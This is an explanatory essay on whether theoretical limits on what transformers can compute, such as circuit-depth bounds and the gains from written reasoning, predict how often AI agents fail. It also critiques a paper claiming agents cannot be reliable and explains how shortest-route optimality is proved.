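# Do worst-case expressivity limits of transformers predict how often AI agents fail?

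## What an expressivity bound claims and what a failure rate measures

The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all published large language models. Since about 2019, theoretical computer scientists have proved theorems about which functions a transformer can and cannot compute, whatever values training gives to its weights (the network's adjustable numbers). These theorems are called expressivity bounds. Over the same period, companies have begun to run language models as agents, which use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, and evaluators have measured how often those agents fail. Some authors argue from the theorems that agents must be unreliable, while others use similar theorems to argue that certain dangers are impossible. Both arguments depend on how a statement about the hardest inputs relates to an average over the inputs that actually occur.

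### From tokens to agents

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe the first stage as a map that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector for the token's position. A stack of layers then rewrites these vectors.

Inside a layer, attention moves information between positions. For each position the network computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v, by multiplying the position's current vector by three weight matrices. The score of position j for position i is

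s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

where d is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function divides exp(s(i, j)) by the sum of all such terms for position i, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Position i then receives the average of the values v(j) under those weights. In a model that generates text, each position draws only on itself and on earlier positions. A small feed-forward network next transforms each position's vector separately, and the following layer starts from the result.

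In one run through its layers, called a forward pass, a transformer computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary from the last layer's vector at the final position. The surrounding software picks one token, often with some randomness, appends it to the text and starts another pass, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes. Within a layer, the hardware can process all positions at once, but each layer needs the output of the one before it. A forward pass therefore has the same number of consecutive stages for a ten-token question as for a 100,000-token file.

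An agent is a language model in a loop with tools, memory and a goal. An ordinary program gives the model the goal and a description of the tools. When the model's output contains a command, such as one to run code or open a web page, the program executes it and appends the result to the model's input. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the agent reaches a resource limit. One task can take many thousands of forward passes, and other software does part of the computing.

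### Circuits, and why depth matters

To prove limits on transformers, theorists compare them with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which takes bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must run in sequence even if everything else runs in parallel. Since a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, a problem about strings of any length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. Complexity classes restrict how size and depth may grow with n. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider circuits a better comparison for transformers than the older hierarchy of grammars and automata, because a transformer is also a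 fixed stack of parallel stages.

AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. Adding two binary numbers is one such problem, even though carrying seems sequential. A carry reaches a given column exactly when some lower column has two 1s and every column in between has at least one. A circuit can check all the candidate columns in parallel, with one layer of ANDs feeding an OR, so its depth stays the same for numbers of any length.

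TC0 adds majority gates, which output 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1. TC0 circuits can therefore easily decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s, which AC0 circuits provably cannot do. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) also places sorting, integer multiplication and integer division in TC0. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists multi-digit addition among the things a constant-depth transformer cannot compute, but the circuit classes do not support that claim.

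NC1 allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, with at most two inputs per gate. One problem in NC1 is to work out where each of five cups ends up after a list of n moves, each of which rearranges the cups. A circuit can merge neighbouring pairs of moves into single moves, halving the list each round, so 1,024 moves take ten rounds. David Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem is as hard as anything in NC1. Nobody has found a way to solve it in constant depth, and most theorists believe there is none. Under standard assumptions, a single forward pass stays within TC0, so it probably can't solve the cups problem once the list is long enough.

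"Probably" is needed because no one has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as open whether TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time, a class that includes all of NC1. AI systems have since settled some large questions in complexity theory, including VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow judged in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

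### The qualifiers

A negative expressivity bound is a claim that no choice of weights lets a network of the stated design compute a given function correctly on all inputs of all lengths. The claim can have up to five qualifiers, which are easy to omit when quoting the result.

Most of these bounds are worst-case statements, meaning that they concern the hardest input of each size. For example, the simplest version of the sorting method quicksort needs about 11,000 comparisons on average for a shuffled list of 1,000 items, but 499,500 for a list that is already in order, which is the worst case. How much the worst case matters depends on how the program is used. It is very unlikely to occur with shuffled lists, but an office that keeps re-sorting sorted files will run into it every day.

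Many expressivity bounds are conditional: they hold only if some unproved conjecture is true. The exponential time hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle about satisfying many constraints at once, requires exponential time. Theorists derived from it that finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances in a network of n people takes time exponential in n. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis. The derivation is still valid, but because its premise is false, it no longer supports the conclusion. Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the conclusions drawn from the hypothesis may still be true.

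The same refutation is an asymptotic result, meaning that it holds as inputs grow without limit but establishes nothing about any particular size. OpenAI's algorithm beats exponential time in this sense. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it remains an exhaustive search until the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, compared with roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

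Bounds on transformers in terms of circuit classes are also asymptotic. They have to be, because a maximum length leaves only finitely many inputs, and a constant-depth lookup table, though absurdly large, could handle them all. Strobl and colleagues still defend using unbounded lengths, pointing out that practical input limits keep growing and that some theoretical difficulties seem to appear at modest lengths.

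The expressivity bound depends on how many bits the network uses to store each number. Suppose a network keeps four decimal places and spreads its attention evenly over 100,000 tokens. Each token's share is 0.00001, which rounds to zero, so the network can no longer take the average. With a fixed number of bits per number, a single forward pass can compute only functions in AC0. Theorists therefore often let the precision grow with the logarithm of the input length, which gives the TC0 bound. Real hardware has fixed precision, but in the standard 16-bit floating-point format an even share rounds to zero only at about 33.5 million tokens.

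Finally, a bound may cover only a single pass. Even if no network can track a long list of cup moves in one pass, a model may still succeed when it writes down the position of the cups after every move and reads its notes back. Written reasoning of this kind ("chain of thought" in the literature) makes the transformer computationally more powerful, so a theorem about a single pass does not carry over to it.

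### Expressible and learnable

Expressivity is about whether weights that solve a problem exist, while learnability is about whether training on finite data finds them. Strobl and colleagues call expressivity a prerequisite for trainability, but a proof that a transformer can solve a problem does not show that a trained one will. A well-known example is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed weights with which a transformer solves it, but in experiments by Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues, trained transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 bits.

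A network that cannot compute a function on all inputs can still learn to match it on every input it will ever receive. A proof that no network computes the function everywhere therefore does not show that trained networks do badly at it.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) similarly distinguishes expressivity results from capacity results. Expressivity results hold for the architecture however it is trained, while capacity results describe what networks of finite depth and width achieve and need experimental support. The paper places practical transformers "far inside" the boundary set by expressivity theory. If that is right, the boundary is a poor predictor of where failures begin.

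Learning theory has not so far supplied the missing failure rates. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) relates a trained transformer's error to the number and length of its training examples, which is closer to what a user wants to know. But its stated aim is to predict how fast error changes with these two quantities and the shape of the tradeoff between them. Its error bounds are worst-case upper limits, so real training may produce lower error.

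### Failure rates, and the gap

A failure rate is the share of attempts that do not succeed, on a stated set of tasks and in a stated setup. Let D(x) be the probability that task x comes up, and p(x) the probability that the system fails on x in that setup. Then

failure rate = sum over all tasks x of D(x) · p(x)

The setup includes the model version, the tools, the time limit, the number of tries and the grading method. Changing any of these can change p. Changing the mix of tasks changes the failure rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an AI agent that books travel fails on 2% of simple bookings and 40% of complicated ones. Its failure rate is 3.9% if one booking in twenty is complicated, and 21% if half of them are.

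Yuan and colleagues define the two quantities side by side: an average error over the training distribution, and a maximum error over all possible inputs. The first can be small while the second is large. (For an agent, even the average is over the wrong distribution if its tasks in use differ from its training data.)

An expressivity bound establishes that every network of the given design gives a wrong answer on some input of some size. There must be infinitely many such inputs, because a circuit could have any finite list of corrections built in. But they can still be a vanishing share of all inputs, or all be longer than any input an agent meets. The bound contains neither D nor p for the tasks that occur, so it is compatible with a failure rate close to zero and with one close to 100%. Fortnow makes the same point about P versus NP in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head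 that Wears the Crown* (2026), where he says that P ≠ NP could be true while solvers and neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

Specialists in transformer theory generally treat the link between formal limits and practical failures as an open question. Strobl and colleagues listed "Do failure cases anticipated from formal models occur in practice?" among the questions for future work, and Kolaitis and Sengupta still call the link to real trained models a central challenge. Yuan and colleagues are less careful. Their survey traces the intrinsic difficulty of discrete reasoning to the transformer's architecture, and takes as a sign of that difficulty best scores of 23.44% on MathArena Apex, a set of hard competition problems, and 29.2% on the top tier of FrontierMath. By November 2026, Fortnow was writing in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards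 Optiland* (2026) that AI models now find proofs of important open problems themselves. A theorem about a fixed design doesn't change from year to year, so it cannot explain a score that is low one year and high the next.

Three further facts would turn a bound into a prediction.

One is the problem size at which the bound starts to limit a network of realistic depth and width. The cups problem shows why this size matters. Merging neighbouring moves takes about 20 rounds for a million moves. If each round needed four layers, an 80-layer network would be deep enough for the whole list, even though no fixed number of layers is enough for this method at every length.

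A worst-case theorem usually also leaves open how common the hard inputs are, but the cups problem is an exception. Inserting a random move and its inverse between each pair of neighbouring moves, and one more random move at the end to undo later, disguises any list of moves as a completely random one. If a family of TC0 circuits got more than two thirds of random lists right at every length, then disguising a list many times and taking a majority vote would give TC0 circuits that get every list right. So if TC0 circuits cannot solve the problem, they must fail on at least a third of random lists, for infinitely many lengths. This failure rate follows from a theorem, but it applies to uniformly random moves at unspecified lengths, and someone would still have to show that an agent's work resembles them.

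The last is whether the theorem describes the system in use. An agent that can run code may count the 1s in a million-bit string with a one-line program. The limit on single passes then applies to the passes that write each token of the program, and writing it is easy. A classifier that must answer in one forward pass, without writing intermediate steps or using tools, is much closer to what the theorists analysed.

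## The depth limit on a single pass and how written reasoning lifts it

The main limit on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass comes from its fixed depth. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with any fixed number of layers can solve only problems in uniform TC0, assuming that every value inside the network has at most c log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant. They explicitly excluded models that read back their own output. Later theorems cover those models and give very different results about what a language model can compute.

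### One layer as a shallow circuit

The proof builds a circuit that reproduces the transformer's calculation layer by layer, mainly by using lookup tables. A function of b bits has 2^b possible inputs, and a circuit of depth 3 can store the answer for each one. NOT gates supply the negated bits, one AND gate recognises each possible input, and for each output bit an OR gate combines the AND gates for the inputs that should make it 1. The table's size grows exponentially with b, but if b is c log n, then 2^b equals n^c, which is polynomial in n. A fixed number of the network's values contain only that many bits, so any operation on them fits into a polynomial-size circuit of depth 3.

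Attention also has to add up n terms, one for each token, which is too much for a table. Threshold gates can do it: TC0 circuits add n numbers of this length in some constant depth, here called s. One transformer layer then costs

3 (scores) + s (their sum) + 3 (weighted values) + s (their sum) + 3 (feed-forward step) = 9 + 2s

and the circuit does this for all positions in parallel. Turning the tokens into vectors costs another 3, so a transformer with L layers becomes a threshold circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)L. The input length n does not appear in the formula. A longer input makes the circuit wider, never deeper.

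The circuit is polynomial in size but enormous. If each position's vector consists of 4,096 numbers of log n bits, the table for a single vector has n^4096 rows. The construction proves a limit, but it doesn't show where a network of realistic size would start to fail.

A circuit family is "uniform" if a single program can generate its circuit for every input length. Without this requirement, theorists could build the right answer for each length into its circuit, and the family could solve problems that no algorithm solves. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a program with O(log n) memory can print their circuit for any input length n, so they could compare transformers with ordinary algorithms. If TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, then no single pass solves systems of linear equations exactly at every size.

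A single pass of a log-precision transformer cannot compute the permanent of a matrix, and this consequence, at least, needs no conjecture. To compute the permanent, you take every way of picking one entry from each row and column, multiply the picked entries together, and add up the products. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside a slightly stricter version of uniform TC0, and Merrill and Sabharwal showed in a 2023 follow-up that log-precision transformers lie inside that version.

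Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have a similar limit, because the parallelism that makes training at scale feasible also keeps the computation shallow. They added that the limit might help learning by narrowing the options, though they had no evidence for this. They also proved that a suitable transformer can evaluate a TC0 circuit in one pass when the input includes a description of the circuit, so a shallow computation can still be powerful.

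### Why five cups

The cups problem from the previous section, known in the literature as composing permutations of five objects, is the standard example of a problem that probably lies beyond this limit. Barrington proved that it is as hard as any problem in NC1, and his proof also explains why the example uses five objects.

Two moves, A and B, can compute x AND y for two bits x and y if the order of the moves affects where the cups end up. The procedure is to do A if x is 1, do B if y is 1, undo A if x is 1, and then undo B if y is 1. If either bit is 0, its move is skipped and the other move, if done, is undone, so the cups return to where they started. The cups end up rearranged only when both bits are 1, because then all four steps happen and A is undone before B.

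With five cups, one can choose A and B so that A, B and the leftover rearrangement each move all five cups in a single cycle. The leftover rearrangement can then serve as A or B in another AND, and so on. A fixed extra move handles NOT. Each level of nesting multiplies the number of moves by four, so a circuit whose depth grows with log n becomes a list of moves of polynomial length. Anyone who could track the cups in constant depth could therefore evaluate any NC1 circuit in constant depth.

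With four cups or fewer, the nested combinations eventually cancel, so TC0 circuits can track the cups through any number of moves. The theoretical difficulty jumps at five cups, although a person watching would hardly notice the difference between four and five.

The theorem therefore rules out tracking five cups in one pass, at every length, only if TC0 differs from NC1.

### TC0 versus NC1 in November 2026

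The question was still open in November 2026. *Applicative theories can count* (Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis, 2026), dated 10 November, lists it among the unresolved relations between classes. Theorists post new results on the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity (ECCC, 2026), and none of its reports numbered 280 to 327 for the year, the latest dated 21 November, announces a separation.

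To study whether two classes of circuits differ in power, theorists often start by separating them "relative to an oracle". They give both kinds of circuit access to the answers to some extra problem and show that one kind can then solve more problems than the other. Antonelli and colleagues point out that for TC0 and NC1 this is no easier than separating them outright, because a separation with an oracle is equivalent to one without it.

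In one respect, a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ looks close. For certain NC1-complete problems, a threshold circuit of depth d needs at least about n^(1 + c^−d) connections, with c around 2.41. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved in 2019 that the same bound for every c above 1 would separate TC0 from NC1. The known bound falls short only in the constant c, but nobody had published an improvement by August 2026.

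Experts disagree about how long such questions will stay open. On 24 November, after the AI-generated proof of VP ≠ VNP, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that settling P versus NP remains "far out of reach for man or machine". A day later, Aaronson (2026), another complexity theorist, wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he expected a proof of P ≠ NP before long. His reason was OpenAI's new proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, because he had never expected a lower bound of that kind to be much easier than P ≠ NP.

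The answer could also go against expectations, as it did in October for the exponential time hypothesis. If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, some family of constant-depth circuits could track five cups, and the standard example of the depth limit would fail. Proving the two classes equal or different would not change any agent's failure rate.

### Writing the arrangement down

Suppose the cups start in the order ABCDE. The first move swaps the cups in places 1 and 2, the second shifts every cup one place to the right (with the last going to the front), and the third swaps places 4 and 5. A model that writes the order after each move produces

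BACDE, EBACD, EBADC

and each entry depends only on the entry before it and the next move. Five cups have 120 possible orders, and there are 120 possible moves, so a table with 14,400 entries covers every step of every list. The model must also fetch the right move: after k entries, it has to attend to move k + 1. Neither task gets deeper as the list grows. If one token stands for each order, a list of n moves takes n passes, and every pass stays well within TC0.

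Written reasoning adds depth by feeding each output into the next pass. An 80-layer model that writes a thousand tokens can apply 80,000 layers in sequence. Only the chosen token passes from the top layer of one pass to the bottom layer of the next, which limits how much information can be carried forward this way. This limit isn't a problem for the cups, because the model only needs to carry forward their current order.

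How much a model gains from writing out its reasoning depends on how the number of tokens it writes grows with n. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out the main cases in 2023, and Zhiyuan Li and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2024 by comparing written reasoning with circuits.

A logarithmic number of reasoning tokens adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^(k log n) possible texts of length k log n. That number is polynomial in n, so a circuit can check all the texts in parallel. For each text, it checks every token at once to see whether the model would have written that token after the ones before it. If the model always picks its most likely token, exactly one text passes every check, and the circuit reads the answer from it. All of this takes constant depth, so the model is still confined to TC0. For a list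 of 1,000 moves, a logarithmic budget would be about ten short notes, or a fixed multiple of ten.

A linear number of tokens is enough for the cups and for any other problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one read through the input.

With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. They cannot solve more, because an ordinary computer can simulate all their steps in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that they can solve every problem in P by having the transformer write a log of the actions of a Turing machine, a standard theoretical model of a computer, and work out each next action from the log. Their construction slightly changes how the network rescales its vectors between layers. Li and colleagues had the model write out the value of each gate of a circuit in turn, so T tokens are enough to evaluate a circuit with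 about T gates. Their proof works even with a fixed number of bits per value, which limits a single pass to problems in AC0.

Transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the length of their written reasoning is unlimited. So the claim that "transformers cannot compute X" is false for every computable X, unless the claim includes a limit on the number of tokens. Anyone who argues that agents must fail because a single pass is shallow has to explain why the agent doesn't write its steps down.

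### How many tokens a problem needs

The results above show that a certain number of tokens is enough, but they don't establish the minimum. For agents, the minimum matters more in practice because developers pay for tokens and often cap them.

The argument about logarithmic budgets shows that if TC0 differs from NC1, no constant multiple of log n tokens is enough to solve the cups problem at every length. This lower bound leaves a wide gap between log n and n. Researchers have closed such gaps for several problems, but only in simplified transformers.

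Alireza Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues did this in 2025 for hard attention, in which each attention head reads from a single position instead of averaging over many. They proved lower bounds for a range of algorithmic problems that match the best known methods up to logarithmic factors. For parity, a hard-attention transformer needs a number of tokens that grows linearly with the length of the string. In 2026 Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues used another simplified model, which limits how much information can flow from any earlier part of the input to the rest. They derived linear lower bounds for three problems:

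- deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s
- finding three matching items
- deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

Neither set of bounds applies to transformers in general. Parity is in TC0, and Chiang and Cholak constructed transformer weights that solve it without written reasoning. A single attention layer can compare the numbers of 1s and 0s by averaging the whole string with equal weights and checking whether the result exceeds one half. The lower bounds matter in practice only if trained networks behave more like the simplified models than like these hand-built solutions. Tomlinson and colleagues found some evidence that they do. The number of tokens their tested reasoning models wrote grew roughly linearly with input length, and the models failed when given too few tokens.

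Even taken at face value, a linear lower bound means only that the amount of reasoning must grow at least in proportion to the input. An input with 10,000 items would need on the order of 10,000 tokens of reasoning, which current models can write. The bound predicts failure only where someone has set a lower token limit, and in that case it is quite useful.

### Padding and looping

Written reasoning adds two things at once: more positions to compute in, and more steps in sequence. Theorists have pulled them apart.

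Padding only adds positions. The software appends blank tokens to the input, and the model processes them in the same pass as the rest. The extra positions help because a plain transformer has only one vector per input token to work with, while a TC0 circuit may have n^5 gates or more. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that transformers with polynomial padding solve exactly the problems in TC0, so padding won't be enough to track the cups if TC0 and NC1 differ.

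Looping adds sequential steps by running the same block of layers repeatedly, with more repeats for longer inputs. About log n repeats are enough to track the cups by merging neighbouring moves, and to decide whether two nodes in a graph are connected. In the same work on padding, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers with polynomial padding and log n repeats can solve exactly the problems in TC1, a class that resembles TC0 but allows logarithmic depth and contains all of NC1.

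Looping tracks the cups much faster than writing, which takes one entry per move. Each round of looping also passes on complete vectors for every position, while each step of written reasoning passes on one token. But most large language models have a fixed number of layers, so in a standard model the sequential steps have to come from the text.

### Does the skill survive longer inputs?

All these theorems concern what some setting of the weights can do. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, studied models that must learn their written reasoning from short examples and then apply it correctly to longer ones. They found that with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of marking positions, the problems for which theory guarantees such length generalization all lie in TC0, even with written reasoning, which removes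 much of the gain.

The result rests on C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count how many earlier positions meet some condition and compare the counts. Earlier work had shown that an idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs on tasks that have a C-RASP program, and real transformers tend to generalize on the same tasks. Kraus and colleagues let such programs write text. For example, to find the parity of 1101, a program alternates between "even" and "odd" until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the string. It writes "even, odd, even, odd", and the last word is the answer. They proved that any yes-or-no problem a C-RASP program can solve by writing text is in TC0.

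Copying arbitrary strings and looking something up by its position both get in the way of going further. The written solution to the cups problem does a lookup by position at every step, when it fetches move k + 1. A model may do this perfectly for lists of the lengths it trained on but lose track of its position in a longer one.

Kraus and colleagues also found that letting the vocabulary grow with the problem gets around the barrier. Each position gets its own label, called a signpost token, and the model finds an item by matching labels instead of counting places. To track a value that changes, the model records each change and omits the steps at which nothing happens. If a memory cell starts at 0, and the log holds two changes from 0 to 1 and one change back, the cell must now contain 1. The model can work this out from the counts alone, without finding the latest entry. With both devices,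 the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length, and the text it writes is only a constant factor longer than the machine's run. In their experiments, small transformers using ordinary written reasoning failed to extend the cups task to longer lists, and the labels helped.

The negative result shows that we can infer very little about trained models from Turing completeness. But it is asymptotic, like the bound on single passes. For a problem outside TC0, the theorem implies that generalization from training length n to some larger test length fails for infinitely many n, but that test length may be far more than ten times n. The theorem also assumes an idealized learner that chooses the simplest model that fits all examples up to length n. And a fixed vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could, in principle, supply separate labels for 100,000 positions, more than many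 tasks need. In practice, whether a model handles a long list correctly may depend on whether someone numbered the items.

### Several agents

Developers often run several agents together, but this mostly doesn't expand the complexity class of problems they can solve. If 1,000 copies of a model each answer in one pass and the majority wins, the vote adds only a single majority gate, so the whole system is still in TC0. If polynomially many agents write polynomially many tokens to one another, one computer could run them all in polynomial time, so the team stays within P. A single model can already solve every problem in P with a polynomial amount of written reasoning.

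A team can save time, though. To follow 1,024 moves, 32 agents could each take 32 moves and write out their combined effect. Five rounds of merging these results in pairs would then give the final answer, for a total of 37 sequential steps instead of 1,024, although the total amount of writing rises slightly. Each agent also reads a much shorter input, which may matter more than speed if models lose track of their position in long ones.

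Some tasks don't divide so well. In 2025, Michael Rizvi-Martel and colleagues analysed the expressivity of such teams on three families of tasks: tracking a changing state (as with the cups), recalling a stored item, and following a chain of k links. They derived bounds on the number of agents, the communication between them and the achievable speedup. Following a chain is hard to divide. Suppose one agent has the fact that Ann reports to Bob, and another has the fact that Bob reports to Carol. Starting from Ann, the second agent can't tell which of its facts matters until it receives a message from the first. When each link is with a different agent, following the chain takes about k messages, one after another, and adding more agents doesn't reduce that number.

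## Published proofs that AI agents cannot be reliable

The best-known attempt to prove that agents must be unreliable relies on counting operations rather than on circuit depth. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) compared the amount of arithmetic a language model performs with the amount a task requires. They concluded that agents can neither carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity nor check whether someone else has done them correctly.

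WIRED brought the argument to a wider audience in January 2026. In that article, Vishal Sikka, one of the paper's two authors and head of the software company Vianai Systems, conceded that components added around a language model can overcome the limit. Every agent has such components, so it is unclear which agents the proof still covers.

### The argument from operation counts

The proof has five steps:

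1. To process N tokens, each represented by a vector of d numbers, a model needs on the order of N²·d operations, because attention compares every token with every other. The number depends only on the length of the input, whatever the input asks for.
2. Some tasks need more operations than that. The examples are listing all strings of a given length, multiplying large matrices, and confirming that a delivery route is the shortest possible.
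3. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, guarantees that allowing more time makes more problems solvable.
4. So a language model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" when its prompt contains a task above the limit.
5. A second agent has the same limit, so it cannot check the first one's work.

To illustrate the first step, Sikka and Sikka ran Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on different prompts of 17 tokens, and it performed 109,243,372,873 operations every time. This confirms that the content of the prompt doesn't affect the number of operations, but the number doesn't fit the formula. The model has about 3.2 billion weights, and applying each weight to each token takes one multiplication and one addition, so 2 × 3.2 billion × 17 already gives about 109 billion. The comparisons between tokens, which are the N²·d part,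 add roughly a tenth of a percent. For short prompts, the number of operations therefore grows in proportion to N, and the true limit is far higher than N²·d suggests. The argument could still hold with a higher limit, but it has other, more serious problems.

### One token or a whole answer

Hillel Wayne, who writes about software verification, raised the main objection in the Lobsters discussion *Hallucination Stations*. The formula gives the amount of computation needed to choose one token, but a model does that computation for every token in its answer. Wayne compared the mistake to arguing that a processor cannot sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work per clock cycle.

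Even with the paper's own formula, an answer of T tokens costs

N²d + (N + 1)²d + ... + (N + T − 1)²d

which is about T³d/3 when the answer is much longer than the prompt. (Real systems store intermediate results and spend less.) The total has no ceiling unless something limits T, which agrees with the theorems on written reasoning.

In the string-listing example, there are 1,048,576 strings of length 20 over two tokens, and writing them all out takes about 21 million tokens. A model that did so would run about 21 million forward passes, so its total computation would grow with the list. It would probably still fail because developers cap the length of answers, but such a cap would stop any other device too.

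Sikka and Sikka extend the claim to finding how many such strings there are, where it is wrong. There are n^k strings of length k over n tokens, and computing this number doesn't require listing them. For two tokens and length 100, eight multiplications give the exact 31-digit number.

### One method or every method

The matrix example has a similar flaw. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, but this is only an upper limit on what the task requires, and the proof needs a lower limit. Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes about n^2.81 steps, and according to the OpenAI proof of November 2026, the best possible exponent is 9/4.

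The proof also contains a confusion between n, the size of the matrices, and N, the length of the prompt. A prompt that contains two n × n matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so N²·d is at least 4n⁴·d, which is more than n³. For n = 100, the schoolbook method needs a million multiplications. The prompt has at least 20,000 tokens, so the formula allows a model the size of Llama-3.2-3B about 1.2 trillion operations in a single pass. The proof's central theorem covers any task of complexity n³ or higher with n smaller than N. This task meets that condition but is far below the supposed limit. The depth limit doesn't rule it out either, because each entry of the product is a sum of products, which TC0 circuits can compute. A trained model may well get such a product wrong, but the operation count gives no reason to expect it.

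The time hierarchy theorem cannot fill the gap because of how it is proved. The hard problem in the proof takes a program's text as input, and solving it means running that program on its own text for a fixed number of steps, then giving the opposite answer. Any program that always finishes within that number of steps must be wrong about its own text, so no such program solves the problem. A program with somewhat more time can solve it, since it only has to simulate the program it is given.

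The theorem proves that one contrived problem is hard. To show that a named task is also hard, someone must prove that a fast method for the task would yield a fast method for the contrived problem. Theorists have done this for chess on n × n boards, which requires exponential time. No one has done it for the shortest-route problem, and a proof that this problem takes more than polynomial time would settle P versus NP.

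Sikka and Sikka also use "hallucinate" for cases in which the model gives the correct answer without having carried out the computation. By that definition, an agent could hallucinate on every task and still have a failure rate of zero.

### Certifying the shortest route

Wayne also objects to the claim that agents cannot check each other. Sikka and Sikka reason that if solving a problem takes n³ steps, checking a solution takes at least as many, but this isn't true in general. The standard counterexample is the NP-complete problems, which nobody knows how to solve quickly even though a proposed solution is quick to check. A simple random test can also check a matrix product in about n² steps.

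But this objection is weaker against the paper's main example of checking, the travelling salesman problem, in which a salesman has to visit n cities and return home by the shortest route. It is easy to check that a proposed route is shorter than 500 km. Checking that no shorter route exists seems harder, because no known form of proof for it is always short.

Sikka and Sikka assume that the checker uses no precomputed bounds, heuristics or approximations, and conclude that it must compare the route with all (n − 1)!/2 possible routes, or about 6 × 10^16 for 20 cities. The conclusion does not follow even under their assumption, because dynamic programming finds the shortest route without comparing every route and uses none of the excluded aids. Richard Bellman and, independently, Michael Held and Richard Karp applied it to the problem in 1962.

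The method relies on the fact that routes share their beginnings. Suppose the salesman has left home, visited Paris, Rome and Vienna, and is now in Vienna. The best way to continue doesn't depend on whether Paris or Rome came first, so only the shorter of the two beginnings is worth keeping. Let C(S, j) be the length of the shortest path that starts at home, visits every city in the set S and ends at city j in S. Then

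C(S, j) = min over i in S, i ≠ j, of [ C(S without j, i) + distance(i, j) ]

The computer fills in this table from small sets to large ones. With 20 cities there are at most 2^20 sets, 20 final cities for each, and 20 candidates for the city before it, which makes about 4 × 10^8 steps. At a billion steps per second, filling in the table takes less than half a second. Going through the routes one at a time, at a billion routes per second, takes almost two years. The computer can then check the proposed route by comparing its length with the shortest length from the table.

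Many others have made the same mistake as Sikka and Sikka. The Washington Post, quoted in the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, reported that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the shortest route through 22 cities. That is about right if the laptop compares routes one by one, but dynamic programming needs only about two billion steps.

For thousands of cities, 2^n is also too large to be feasible, so the proof of optimality has to come from lower bounds. One simple bound uses non-overlapping discs, each centred on a city. Any route has to enter and leave every disc, travelling at least the radius each time, so its length is at least twice the sum of the radii. For four cities at the corners of a square with 10 km sides, discs of radius 5 km give a bound of 40 km. The route around the square is 40 km long, which proves that it is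 the shortest without checking any other route.

Discs alone rarely give a bound that tight. Mathematicians get better ones from linear programming, a method for minimising a sum under constraints that are themselves sums. It gives each link between two stops a value between 0 and 1, where a real route would use only 0 (not taken) and 1 (taken). The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes the two basic rules:

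- The values of the links at each stop add up to 2, because a route arrives once and leaves once.
- For any group of stops, the values of the links that leave the group add up to at least 2, because otherwise the solution could consist of several separate loops.

Every real route obeys these rules, so no route can be shorter than the linear program's minimum. If the minimum is too low to settle the matter, the software adds further rules that all routes obey and that the current fractional solution breaks. These are called cutting planes. When they stop helping, it picks a link and splits the problem in two, one version with the link and one without, and bounds each version separately. (The disc radii are a solution to a companion problem of the linear program, called its dual, and every solution of the dual gives a valid bound.)

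Wikipedia's *Traveling Salesman Problem* recounts that George Dantzig, Delbert Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson developed the cutting-plane method in the 1950s and used it to solve a 49-city problem. By 1998 the record was 13,509 cities, and the University of Waterloo's *Solution of a 15,112-city TSP* reports the next record, set in 2001. In 2006 Concorde, the leading program of this kind, solved a problem whose 85,900 points were locations on a computer chip. The researchers published data and code that let others confirm the tour is optimal.

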